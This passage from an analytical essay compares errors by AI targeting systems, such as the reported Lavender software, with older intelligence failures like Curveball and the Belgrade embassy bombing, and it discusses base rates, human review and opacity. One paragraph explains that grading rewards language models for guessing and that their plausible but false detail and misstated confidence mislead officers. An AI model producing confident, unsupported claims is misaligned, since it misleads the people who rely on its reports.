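| 0.90 to 0.96 | 240 | 0.93 | 28 | 12% |
| 0.97 to 1.00 | 70 | 0.98 | 23 | 33% |

The software is working properly, but its scores fit a test set in which half the buildings are military, and in this province one in a hundred is. An analyst who knows both base rates can correct a score by converting it to odds and adjusting for the difference. The depot's score of 0.91 gives odds of 0.91 to 0.09, or about 10 to 1. The odds that a building was military before anyone looked at its picture were 1 to 1 in the test set, but they are 1 to 99 in the province. The corrected odds are therefore about 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9 per cent. Even that is probably too high for the depot, because walled yards with masts were usually barracks in the training pictures.

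The scores are still useful for ranking. Sites in the top band are military more than six times as often as sites in the bottom band, so an officer with time to examine only 70 buildings should start with the top band. But she should not treat a score of 0.98 as a 98% probability that a site is military.

### Old data on a new screen

A screen that refreshes every minute can display a label based on a photograph from last year. If 2 per cent of military sites pass into civilian use each month, about 22 per cent of the labels will be wrong after a year, even if the classifier labelled every site correctly on the day of the photograph.

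Human Rights Watch (2024) found a possible real case in the source code of a website where the Israeli military published evacuation information for Gaza. The code contained population figures for 620 blocks, and the figures were consistent with ten-year-old census data. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used them, although they resembled the data in press descriptions of a system for monitoring evacuation. A planner who relied on such figures after hundreds of thousands of people had moved could badly misjudge how many civilians a strike would endanger.

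Human Rights Watch warns that a mobile phone is an unreliable stand-in for a person, because people in a war may suddenly change numbers or devices. A system can therefore have a phone's current location but a months-old record of who carries it.

### Fluent text as a sign of evidence

When a human analyst writes that a compound has a guarded north gate and that lorries arrive after dark, the detail is some evidence that he looked, because inventing it would take effort and could get him fired. A language model can generate the same detail just as easily when no picture or report supports it. An officer who judges a briefing by how specific it is therefore uses a test that works fairly well for people but poorly for the model. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that AI errors are currently often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious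 failures. CSET warns that language models can also make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

The way developers grade a model can encourage such errors. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so training on these grades rewards guessing. If asked how sure it is, the model may also be wrong about that, because it generates that reply in the same way as the rest. As with a score of 0.91, somebody must check how often statements described as "highly confident" turn out to be true.

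Summaries can also hide errors made at an earlier step. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, describes Israeli software for processing intercepted Arabic conversations. Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish their conversations from talk about fruit. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic systems could not interpret important slang. If a language model turned such output into a fluent English paragraph, a commander could not tell which sentence depended on a misinterpreted word.

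### How much a reviewer can repair

Armies usually respond to such problems by having a person review each flag. How much this helps depends on what share of the false flags and what share of the true flags the reviewer rejects.

In the first region, a careful reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the false flags and 5 per cent of the true ones, while a hurried reviewer rejects 10 per cent and 1 per cent respectively.

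| Situation | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First region, no review | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| New region, no review | 90 | 1,980 | 4.3% |
| First region, careful reviewer | about 86 | 198 | about 30% |
| First region, hurried reviewer | about 89 | 891 | about 9% |

The careful reviewer removes 792 civilian sites from the list, along with four or five military ones. This greatly improves the list, but seven in ten of the sites she approves are still civilian. The hurried reviewer leaves the list almost unchanged, yet a person would be on record as having approved every target on it. A reviewer who rejects 5 per cent of true flags would have to reject about 99 per cent of false ones for 90 per cent of the remaining flags to be correct.

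Adding reviewers helps if they are independent. If a second reviewer as careful as the first checked the remaining flags, about 67 per cent of the flags left after that check would be correct, and after a third reviewer, about 91 per cent. The list would then contain 77 of the 100 military sites. But this calculation assumes that each reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors the previous ones missed. Three people looking at the same ambiguous photograph are likely to make the same mistake, and in Skitka's simulated flights, pairs of participants missed about as much as people working alone. A reviewer with different evidence, such as a telephone call to the water authority, can catch errors that nobody could find in the picture.

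Time limits all of this. At four minutes each, 1,080 flags take 72 hours. At 20 seconds each, they take six.

### Lavender, as its users described it

The figure of 20 seconds comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with Local Call into the Israeli targeting software of that name, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff hand-checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had correctly identified 90 per cent of them as affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One senior officer said he spent 20 seconds on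 each target, to make sure it was a man.

The staff checked people whom Lavender had already flagged, so their 90 per cent, unlike the classifier's, directly measures the share of flags that were correct. The base-rate calculation that produced 8.3 per cent therefore does not apply to it. If the sample was sound and its result held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so that is fewer than two in every thousand of those who were not militants. If that rate rose to five in a thousand while the system found the same number of militants, more than 11,000 people would be wrongly marked, and the share of correct flags would fall to about 75 per cent.

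The rate could well have risen. Dwoskin reports that a person's score could go up if they often changed address or phone number, or if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Frequent moves might distinguish some militants from their neighbours in peacetime, but civilians also move repeatedly in a war that displaces most of the population. One of +972's sources said that Palestinians changed phones all the time. It is not known whether the developers adjusted for this.

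It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. A person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used the term as loosely, they may have counted a rescue worker on the Hamas government's payroll as correctly identified. +972 describes the sample as measuring affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the remaining 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. Far fewer people belong to the military wing than are affiliated with Hamas, so well over 10 per cent of the people marked could have been non-fighters.

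The rating probably measured how closely a person resembled known militants. In 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, presented a tool for "finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers supply a list of known members of a category and a large set of people whose status is unconfirmed. The software identifies features common among the known members and searches for them in the larger set. The training data contain no confirmed civilians, so someone has to estimate separately how many militants there are before a resemblance can be converted into a probability. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) likewise describe a statistical "likeness" converted to a scale of 1 to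 100. A rating of 90 on such a scale means a 90 per cent chance of being a militant only if someone has calibrated it.

### What the Israeli military and later reporting dispute

The Israel Defense Forces reject much of this account. According to the IDF (2024), Lavender is a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and a person's inclusion in it cannot be the sole basis for an attack. It says a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

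That denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, and the people who spoke to The Washington Post also described a score for the likelihood of membership. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The rest of the IDF's account is harder to test because it mainly describes what the regulations require, while +972's witnesses describe what officers did. Both accounts could be true if officers broke the rules or superiors relaxed them.

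It is uncertain how long the reviews took. Kahn and colleagues judge that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected confidence levels that commanders had accepted. They cite Dwoskin's article, which supports them only in part. It states that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel, a related system that marks buildings, took between three minutes and five hours. It also reports that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person recalled times when the only check was that the target was male. Practice probably varied between units and weeks, so neither "20 seconds" nor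 "up to five hours" describes all the reviews.

+972's witnesses disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, yet others dated the approval to rely on Lavender to about two weeks into the war. The evidence for the 10 per cent error rate is weaker than the evidence that a score existed, because the rate depends on the accounts of +972's unnamed officers and nobody has published the sample.

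The choice to check the target's sex matters more than how long the check took. According to the senior officer, most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, brother or other man. Listening for a male voice cannot expose that error, however long the reviewer listens. In the terms of the worked example, the check rejected none of the false flags in the group where the officer said they were most common.

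### A category that moves with the threshold

A person had to choose the rating above which someone counted as a target, and +972's sources said this threshold changed. The senior officer said they attacked at a lower threshold on days with too few targets, because superiors kept demanding more. The number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the bar was low, the system marked police officers and civil defence staff. Rehak concludes that the military adjusted the threshold to the aircraft and ammunition available. His account draws largely on the same journalism, so it does not independently confirm what the sources said.

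If the army lowered the threshold from 80 to 75, a man rated 78 would be reclassified from civilian to Hamas operative, even though nobody had learned anything new about him. An officer who saw only the label "Hamas operative" would take it for a finding about the man, but it would also reflect how many targets the army wanted that day.

A lower threshold also makes an old error rate misleading. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 people with the highest ratings are militants, and that the army finds 90 per cent accuracy in a sample of them. It then lowers the threshold and adds another 10,000 people, of whom 5,000 are militants. The whole list is now 70 per cent correct, but only half of the new names are. An officer who still relies on the sample believes that each new name is 90 per cent likely to be correct. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that Israeli systems routinely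 ran at confidence levels as low as 80 per cent. A reader cannot convert that percentage into a share of mistaken targets without knowing how it was calculated.

### Not knowing an error rate, and accepting it

The officer who approves the water depot does not know how often the classifier is wrong about such places. If she knew that only 8.3 per cent of flags were correct, she would probably want a second photograph. Lavender's users, according to +972 Magazine, already knew about its 10 per cent error rate. One said that mistakes were "treated statistically", so an operator who was unsure about a particular target could rely on the average and go ahead. Another argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time, and that one had to accept the margin of error, including attacks on the wrong person. Experts in international law and AI warfare also told the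 magazine that the destruction in Gaza resulted from human decisions.

Accepting a known error rate is a policy, and it can be defensible where mistakes do little harm or the alternative is worse. The senior officer argued that the alternative was worse. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. Grief and anger do distort judgment, but to support his argument he needed to compare Lavender's errors with those of such soldiers, and he did not. The army's earlier procedure also relied on cross-checking evidence about each person, rather than on a grieving soldier's guess. The army dropped that procedure for junior targets because there were too many of them.

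Two of +972's sources said that the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative whom Lavender marked. If the man was not an operative, a strike within that allowance could kill him and 15 other civilians for no military gain. An error rate that counts only wrongly marked names leaves out those other deaths. The IDF denies that it assesses civilian harm by category and says it weighs each strike individually.

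People can knowingly accept one error rate without knowing another. Officers who knew that one name in ten was wrong in the original sample may not have known the rate after the threshold fell. Senior commanders may not have known that there was an error rate to ask about. Dwoskin reports that they received intelligence without being told whether it came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew. Telling the analysts about the 10 per cent error rate would have changed little, because they had already decided to accept it, but a commander who believed he was reading an analyst's conclusion had not made that decision.

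## Bad intelligence, the older problem

An analyst's conclusion can mislead a commander just as badly when no software was involved. Bad intelligence is a false, stale or unsupported report about the world that results from problems with sources, collection or human analysis. Intelligence can go wrong in at least six places, and an error in any of them could have put the water depot on a target list.

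| Where it goes wrong | How the depot becomes "military" |
|---|---|
| Source | An informant who wants money says that soldiers sleep there, or a neighbour honestly mistakes the guards for soldiers |
| Deception by an opponent | The enemy parks army lorries in the yard to draw fire away from a real barracks |
| Records | The army once used the compound but left three years ago, and nobody updated the file |
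| Collection | Nobody has photographed the gate or spoken to anyone who works there, so analysts guess from the roof |
| Analysis | An analyst who expects a command post takes the radio mast as proof of one |
| Pressure from the people served | A general wants ten more targets by Friday, and a doubtful building becomes a probable one |

When leaders ignore a sound report, the problem is different, and better spies would not solve it. Paul Pillar, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), points out that American agencies judged before the 2003 war that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States, or give them to terrorists, unless it invaded. After a disaster, people often disagree about whether the intelligence was bad or leaders ignored it. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing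 the Facts or Missing the Mark?* (2011), some critics blamed the agencies for giving no warning of the attacks of 11 September 2001, while others said that the White House had ignored one.

### Four accounts of why it happens

Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), asked how Japan could surprise a government that was reading its diplomatic codes. She concluded that the signals (clues that pointed to the attack) were mixed in with much more noise (material that pointed elsewhere or nowhere). On the morning of the attack, radar operators in Hawaii detected the approaching aircraft, and an officer took them for American bombers due from the mainland. His guess was reasonable, and the clue stands out only in hindsight.

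Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA, put more of the blame on how analysts think. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) he argued that people fit new information into what they already believe, and that more information can make them surer without making them more accurate. He cited an experiment in which experienced racing handicappers received between 5 and 40 facts about each race. As they received more, their confidence rose but their predictions did not improve. Heuer wanted analysts to list several explanations and look for evidence that would rule some of them out. A radio mast is as likely at a water authority as at a barracks, so it should not count in favour of either.

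Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, doubted that better analysis could prevent intelligence failures. He argued that the major ones are due mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, sometimes for understandable reasons. In May 1973 Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, overestimated the danger of an attack. By the time Egypt and Syria did attack that October, this mistake had left him without the credibility to challenge his intelligence officers, who were wrong. Betts also repeated a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and claimed to have been wrong only twice. His record was accurate but useless because he missed both wars, just as software that labels every site "civilian" can be accurate overall but miss every military site.

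Robert Jervis, a political scientist who examined the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution, separates two meanings of failure in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). Later events may contradict an estimate, or the estimate may fall short of what good work could have achieved. The best inference from the evidence may still be false. Jervis objects to the complaint that analysts failed to "connect the dots" before September 2001, because there are countless dots. If the attackers had used trucks carrying chemicals, he suggests, investigators would be lamenting missed reports about Arabs at truck-driving schools.

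These accounts differ on what reform can achieve. If the fault lies in analysts' habits, training should help, but it does little about a leader who dismisses them. Jervis also admits that because investigators study failures, they cannot tell whether the same habits were just as common when the estimates were right.

### Curveball and the Iraqi weapons estimate

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told their government with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official inquiry that reported in 2005, traces the change largely to one man, codenamed Curveball.

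Curveball, an Iraqi, reached Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), he told German intelligence that Iraq had plants for producing biological weapons, some of them mobile. The Germans shared his statements with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) but would not let Americans question him. He spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans translated his words into German, and the Americans translated the German into English. By September 2001 the DIA had circulated almost 100 reports from him.

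Nobody on the American side had established who Curveball was or what he could have seen. The DIA's collectors told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that judging the source was the analysts' job. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and it was. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that his mobile plants supposedly used. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

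Analysts used similar reasoning about Iraq's aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. By then they were counting evidence both for and against their view as support for it, a habit that Heuer's method was meant to break.

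The wording of the estimate made the evidence look broader than it was. Its drafters attributed the claim about mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources", although Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and three other people had supplied one each. The DIA had declared one of those three a fabricator in May 2002. It sent out a notice but did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning. By July they were using the report again. The drafters also called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible, but a reader outside the agencies would take it to mean he was reliable.

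Some CIA officers did object. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the European division, said a German representative warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, later wrote that the representative denied using that word. Drumheller gave the warning little weight at first because he assumed the agencies had other sources. At a meeting on 19 December, one of his officers argued that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had visited certain places. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the expert on the case and played down the doubts in his summary.

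Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, denied that anyone had warned them. The commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but found no evidence that CIA leaders passed them to Colin Powell, the secretary of state. Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons plants. Curveball had claimed to be present at a fatal accident in 1998, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

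Whether political pressure shaped the estimate is still disputed. The commission found no evidence of it, and analysts uniformly denied that it had changed their judgments. Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission's own report describes the CIA as reluctant, in late 2003, to admit the fabrication because of how this would look to its leaders and to "downtown". That episode came after the invasion, so it is better evidence of embarrassment than of pressure on the original estimate. Rovner (2012) blames pre-war pressure for the way the agencies treated worst-case scenarios. Jervis expected to agree but came to side largely with the official inquiries. His view has some support, since the agencies began raising their estimates in 2000, before George W. Bush took office, and other countries' services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. But in December 2000 analysts still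 wrote that they could not confirm production, and by September 2002 Tenet was telling senators "we know". The analysts' denials don't rule out pressure, since people may not notice that it has hardened their language.

Jervis concludes that better work would have made the estimate less certain but not reversed it. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to find against Saddam in a civil suit but not to convict him in a criminal trial. He doubts that a more cautious estimate would have changed Bush's mind. It might have mattered to Powell and to legislators, who overcame their reluctance only because they believed the threat was growing.

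### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away. No source had lied, and the Americans had the correct street address for the headquarters. CIA director George Tenet explained the error to Congress in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

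An air strike needs coordinates, which an address does not provide. In mid-April an intelligence officer consulted three maps, but none showed the headquarters. He then estimated its position with "intersection" and "resection", land-navigation techniques for locating distant points, and mistook the embassy building for the headquarters. These techniques give only an approximate position and are unsuitable for aerial targeting.

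Other staff then checked several databases for embassies, hospitals and similar places near those coordinates. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still placed it at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away, so the check found nothing. A further review compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping analyst had entered in a database, which could not show whether they marked the right building. Tenet called this review circular.

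American officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 report gave its address, but nobody had entered the address in the databases, which the agencies built to catalogue targets rather than places to avoid. Officials at the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* had pointed to an outdated 1997 map. Tenet thought that critics made too much of the map, because city maps go out of date immediately and the databases should have caught the error. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that Tenet had listed the state of intelligence databases among his top concerns two months before the bombing.

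The CIA reviewed the proposed target at three meetings, but nobody discussed how the officer had located it. Tenet said the guess "took on the mantle of fact". Testifying on the same day as Tenet, John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, said that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had named the method (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). They normally assumed at that stage that somebody had already located the target properly, and asked instead about its military value and the risk to civilians.

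One intelligence officer, who was not responsible for the target, doubted its location because he remembered information that placed the headquarters a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples on 4 May and found support for his view that evening, but left for training before he could pass it on. On 7 May he learned that the building was on that night's target list. When he reached someone in Naples, the aircraft was already on its way, and the people there understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target belonging to the same agency. His doubts about the location were sound, but they never reached a senior official.

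Hamre said that the system for locating targets had worked in 99.9 per cent of cases, with one such error among 900 targets. That figure includes oil refineries and railway yards, which he acknowledged are much easier to find than an office in a city. It is also little evidence about the CIA's procedure, because the agency had picked only one target in the whole campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). Both men spoke for institutions that had made the mistake. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that Beijing would not accept the American apology.

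### Defences, and the questions they allow

The oldest formal defence is to grade sources. NATO forces use a letter from A to F to rate a source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 to rate how likely the information is to be true. F and 6 mean that the rater cannot judge. With two marks, a reader can consider separately whether the source is usually right and whether anything else supports the claim. The single word "credible" hid the difference between Curveball's reliability, which might have deserved an F, and his information, which might have deserved a 2, "probably true", because it seemed to fit other reports.

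A grade also has to stay with the report. After the war, the DIA began attaching fabrication notices electronically to the reports they concerned. But the WMD Commission found in 2005 that the agencies still had no system for tracing which finished papers relied on which source. They lacked provenance, the record of where a claim came from, how old it is and what was done to it. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether five papers all rely on the same source.

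Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets standards for American analysts. They must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. The revised directive also ties words to probabilities, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent. Such definitions can prevent the kind of confusion Jervis notes among British officials, who thought "likely" and "probable" meant different things, while the analysts used them interchangeably.

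Stated confidence lets a reader ask how sure the analysts are and why. The 2002 estimate stated high confidence, which shows how little such a statement is worth without the reasons. Short papers make this problem worse. The commission criticised the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles for the president each morning, because its headlines left no room for doubt and repeated items from one source looked like confirmation.

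Separating fact from judgment would have helped in Belgrade. Coordinates look like a measurement, so a reader has no reason to question them unless the folder says that an officer estimated the position from maps that did not show the building. Hamre suggested including a description of the method, with stricter standards for city offices than for refineries. But separating fact from judgment depends on writers recognising their own judgments. Analysts who had treated the existence of Iraq's weapons as settled for years might have labelled it a fact.

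The last defence is to commission a competing analysis, for example from a "red team" that attacks the prevailing view. This lets readers consider other explanations for the evidence. Jervis found no such exercise on Iraq's weapons as a whole, but he doubts one would have changed the estimate. Even opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world had not proposed the explanation that now seems correct.

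Betts objected more generally that competition strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and that leaders who are not experts have difficulty choosing between experts who disagree. The meeting of 19 December 2002 went much as he feared, because the official in charge heard both sides and trusted the person who knew the reports best. Leaders also lack time to read competing papers. Betts wrote that even he, briefly a junior member of the National Security Council staff, never had time for all the analyses relevant to his work.

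## How accepting a machine's error differs from acting on bad intelligence

An officer who reads that a water depot is "military" approves the strike, whether an informant lied about the depot or a classifier mislabelled it. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider as saying, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Schneider began her career as a US Air Force intelligence officer and directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She says bad officers do not tell colleagues how uncertain the data's origin is, and may never have asked about it. According to Schneider, this happens with or without AI, but AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see where the data come from.

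Those are both differences of degree. A bolder claim is that the machine's error is a different kind of problem, which better intelligence gathering would not solve.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument runs as follows.

1. Bad intelligence misreports the world.
2. A classification that people have handed to a machine can be wrong even though everything fed into the machine is true.
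3. To detect such an error, a person has to know the system's error pattern, which is different from knowing the source or the region.
4. A decision maker without that knowledge will not ask the right question, or will not know how far to discount the answer.
5. Better intelligence alone therefore does not cure the problem.

Bad intelligence and the red label on the depot both misrepresent the world, so the difference between them must be where the error enters. An informant who falsely claims that soldiers sleep in the compound supplies false information. The classifier started from accurate information, a sharp, recent picture of the yard with its lorries and mast, and the error entered only when it labelled the picture.

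People also misclassify things. The analysts who misjudged Iraq's aluminium tubes had accurate measurements, and the officer who mistook the Chinese embassy for a Yugoslav headquarters had the headquarters' correct address. Human analysts have always produced both false reports and false classifications, so the distinction between them is not enough to separate a machine's error from a human one.

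It is also clearer to count only data about the case at hand as inputs, and to treat training as part of how the system works. If training pictures counted, someone could blame the depot's label on bad data, even though those pictures accurately showed real barracks in another country and were only a poor guide to this province. Inputs can also be true without being complete. Those about the depot were not false just because they lacked a photograph of the sign on the gate, which would have exposed the error.

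Machines may also cope worse than people with inputs that are slightly wrong. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, write that small errors in a computer's input may cause big errors in its output, and that automatic error control looks for irregularities in data without trying to establish whether the data make sense. Suppose a clerk swaps two digits in a grid reference, which places a barracks in the middle of a lake. A colleague with a map would notice the error, but a program that checks only the length of the number would miss it. The paper was written before chatbots came into general use, and a current language model might well detect the error, though an officer could not count on it.

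The argument depends mostly on the claim about error patterns, which is too strong as it stands. The officer can discover that the compound is a depot by telephoning the water authority, without knowing anything about classifiers. A sergeant who grew up in the province might recognise the yard at a glance. But the officer cannot make a telephone call about each of 1,080 flags, so she needs to know the error pattern to decide which ones to doubt. She could not learn from an informant's record, or from a good grasp of local politics, that the software makes errors on walled yards with masts.

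Invented figures can illustrate how much this could help. Suppose that outdated pictures cause 250 of the province's 990 false flags, and that what the software learned in training causes the other 740. Suppose also that 600 of those 740 false flags, and 20 of the 90 true flags, are walled yards with masts.

| What the army does | True flags left | False flags left | Share of flags that are correct |
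|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Replaces every outdated picture | 90 | 740 | about 11% |
| Sets aside walled yards with masts for a telephone call | 70 | 390 | about 15% |
| Both | 70 | 140 | about 33% |

Perfect pictures barely improve the list, because most of the errors did not come from the pictures. Knowing the error pattern improves it somewhat more, but requires 620 telephone calls. A modest form of the conclusion therefore holds. Better inputs do not fix errors that come from the system itself, but better intelligence from other sources, such as a call to the water authority, can catch them.

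Reasoning alone cannot settle whether an uninformed decision maker will fail to ask the right question, because that is a prediction about behaviour. It is surely not true of everyone. An officer who knows only that all software makes mistakes can still ask what this software gets wrong. She may not get a useful answer at two in the morning, and without both base rates she cannot work out that 0.91 should be about 9 per cent. Knowing about a flaw does not guarantee caution either. The loan officer whom Jovchevski and colleagues imagine knows about the gap in his software's data and still defers to the software.

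### Judging a speaker and judging an instrument

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything we learn from another person's word, and they disagree about what a listener must do before believing it. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, rejects the view that people may trust any speaker blindly unless they notice a reason not to. She argues that a listener should always be assessing the speaker's sincerity and competence, usually unconsciously. A speaker is sincere if he believes what he says. He is competent on a point if, were he to assert it sincerely, it would be true.

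Insincerity often shows in a person's manner, because few people are expert liars. Honest error is harder to detect, and a listener usually has to know something of the speaker's talents and failings to judge their competence. Fricker makes an exception for matters on which people are nearly always right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On these matters, the listener may assume the speaker is competent while staying alert for signs that they aren't.

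Knowing a speaker's "talents and failings" is close to knowing an error pattern, which counts against the idea that machines demand a wholly new sort of knowledge. When a lieutenant reports that a compound is military, the officer draws on what she knows of him. She may know that he is good at identifying vehicles but too quick to see command posts. A classifier has no sincerity to assess, so she has to rely on judging its competence, which is harder to judge than sincerity. She also can't use common sense about what people get right. Someone who can tell a tank from a tractor can almost certainly tell a water tanker from an army lorry, because human abilities tend to occur in familiar combinations. Software that recognises barracks almost perfectly may still fail on a picture that a child would easily identify.

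The contrast is weaker in intelligence work than in everyday conversation. Fricker does not let a listener presume that a speaker is competent on subjects where people are often wrong. The purpose of a foreign compound is surely one of those subjects, so the officer needs to know about the lieutenant's own competence too. She also loses little by having no face to read, because psychologists generally find that people detect lies only slightly better than chance.

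Fricker also says that a listener can extrapolate from a speaker's record, but that an explanation of why he said this particular thing is better evidence and should prevail where the two conflict. The system's 90 per cent accuracy is a record of this kind. The explanation that it learned to associate masts with barracks gives the officer a reason to distrust this label, however good the record looks.

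Ernest Sosa took a very different view in 2006. According to Freiman and Miller, he regards testimony as a form of knowledge from instruments, because what matters in both is that the output reliably tracks the truth. An ordinary person relies on GPS with little or no idea of what it depends on. If Sosa is right, the lieutenant and the classifier differ only in how reliable they are.

Freiman and Miller object that his perfectly reliable instrument doesn't exist, since people have to work to make instruments reliable. Early thermometers that used different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but disagreed in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted them against one another, guided by theories about what caused the discrepancy. Even atomic clocks tick at slightly different rates, so standard time is a weighted average of several, and technicians recalibrate those that drift too far. An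 army with a single classifier has nothing to compare it with. The classifier may do well on every test picture, just as the thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, and still make mistakes on pictures the test didn't cover.

Sosa's view does not excuse the officer. Even if she does not need to understand the classifier, it must be reliable in this province, and it is not, because only 8.3 per cent of its military flags are correct.

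An example that Fricker discussed in 2015, and that Freiman and Miller take up, comes closer to showing a difference in kind. An automated voice at an airport announces departure times. No speaker is telling anyone anything, but a traveller who finds this out has no less reason to believe the announcement, because it relays what airline staff know. In the officer's case, nobody ever judged that the compound was military. If she traced the label back, she would find a photograph, some training pictures and a threshold, but no person who had made the claim. Nobody judges the temperature before a thermometer displays it either, but this does no harm because nobody mistakes the reading for a considered opinion, whereas the officer may well mistake the label for one.

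### Opaque people and opaque machines

Critics of the distinction can point out that nobody can observe the lieutenant's thinking either. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computational science, but by his definition the lieutenant's quick reading of a photograph is opaque to the officer, and largely to the lieutenant himself. Crooked Timber (2026) notes that many of our own brain processes are inaccessible to us, although we can track their inputs and outputs.

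Humphreys recognized that large scientific teams also produce results that no single member fully understands, but he thought computing was opaque because its calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it is unclear which elements count as relevant. If they are large steps, there are few and a scientist can know something about each, but if they are single additions, most may not matter. He proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also defends the view that opacity comes in degrees.

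Machines are not always more opaque than people. A program built on a few hand-written rules may be much easier to follow than an experienced lieutenant's hunch, while a large neural network is probably harder. The critics are therefore right that opacity alone does not make a machine's error a different kind of error.

Defenders of the distinction reply that the officer can question the lieutenant. If she asks how he knows, he can mention the mast, and if she says that the water authority has masts too, he can look again. Investigators can ask similar questions after a disaster. War on the Rocks cites the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed. War on the Rocks warns that investigators could not learn from a mistake in this way if a system nominated targets by a process nobody could follow.

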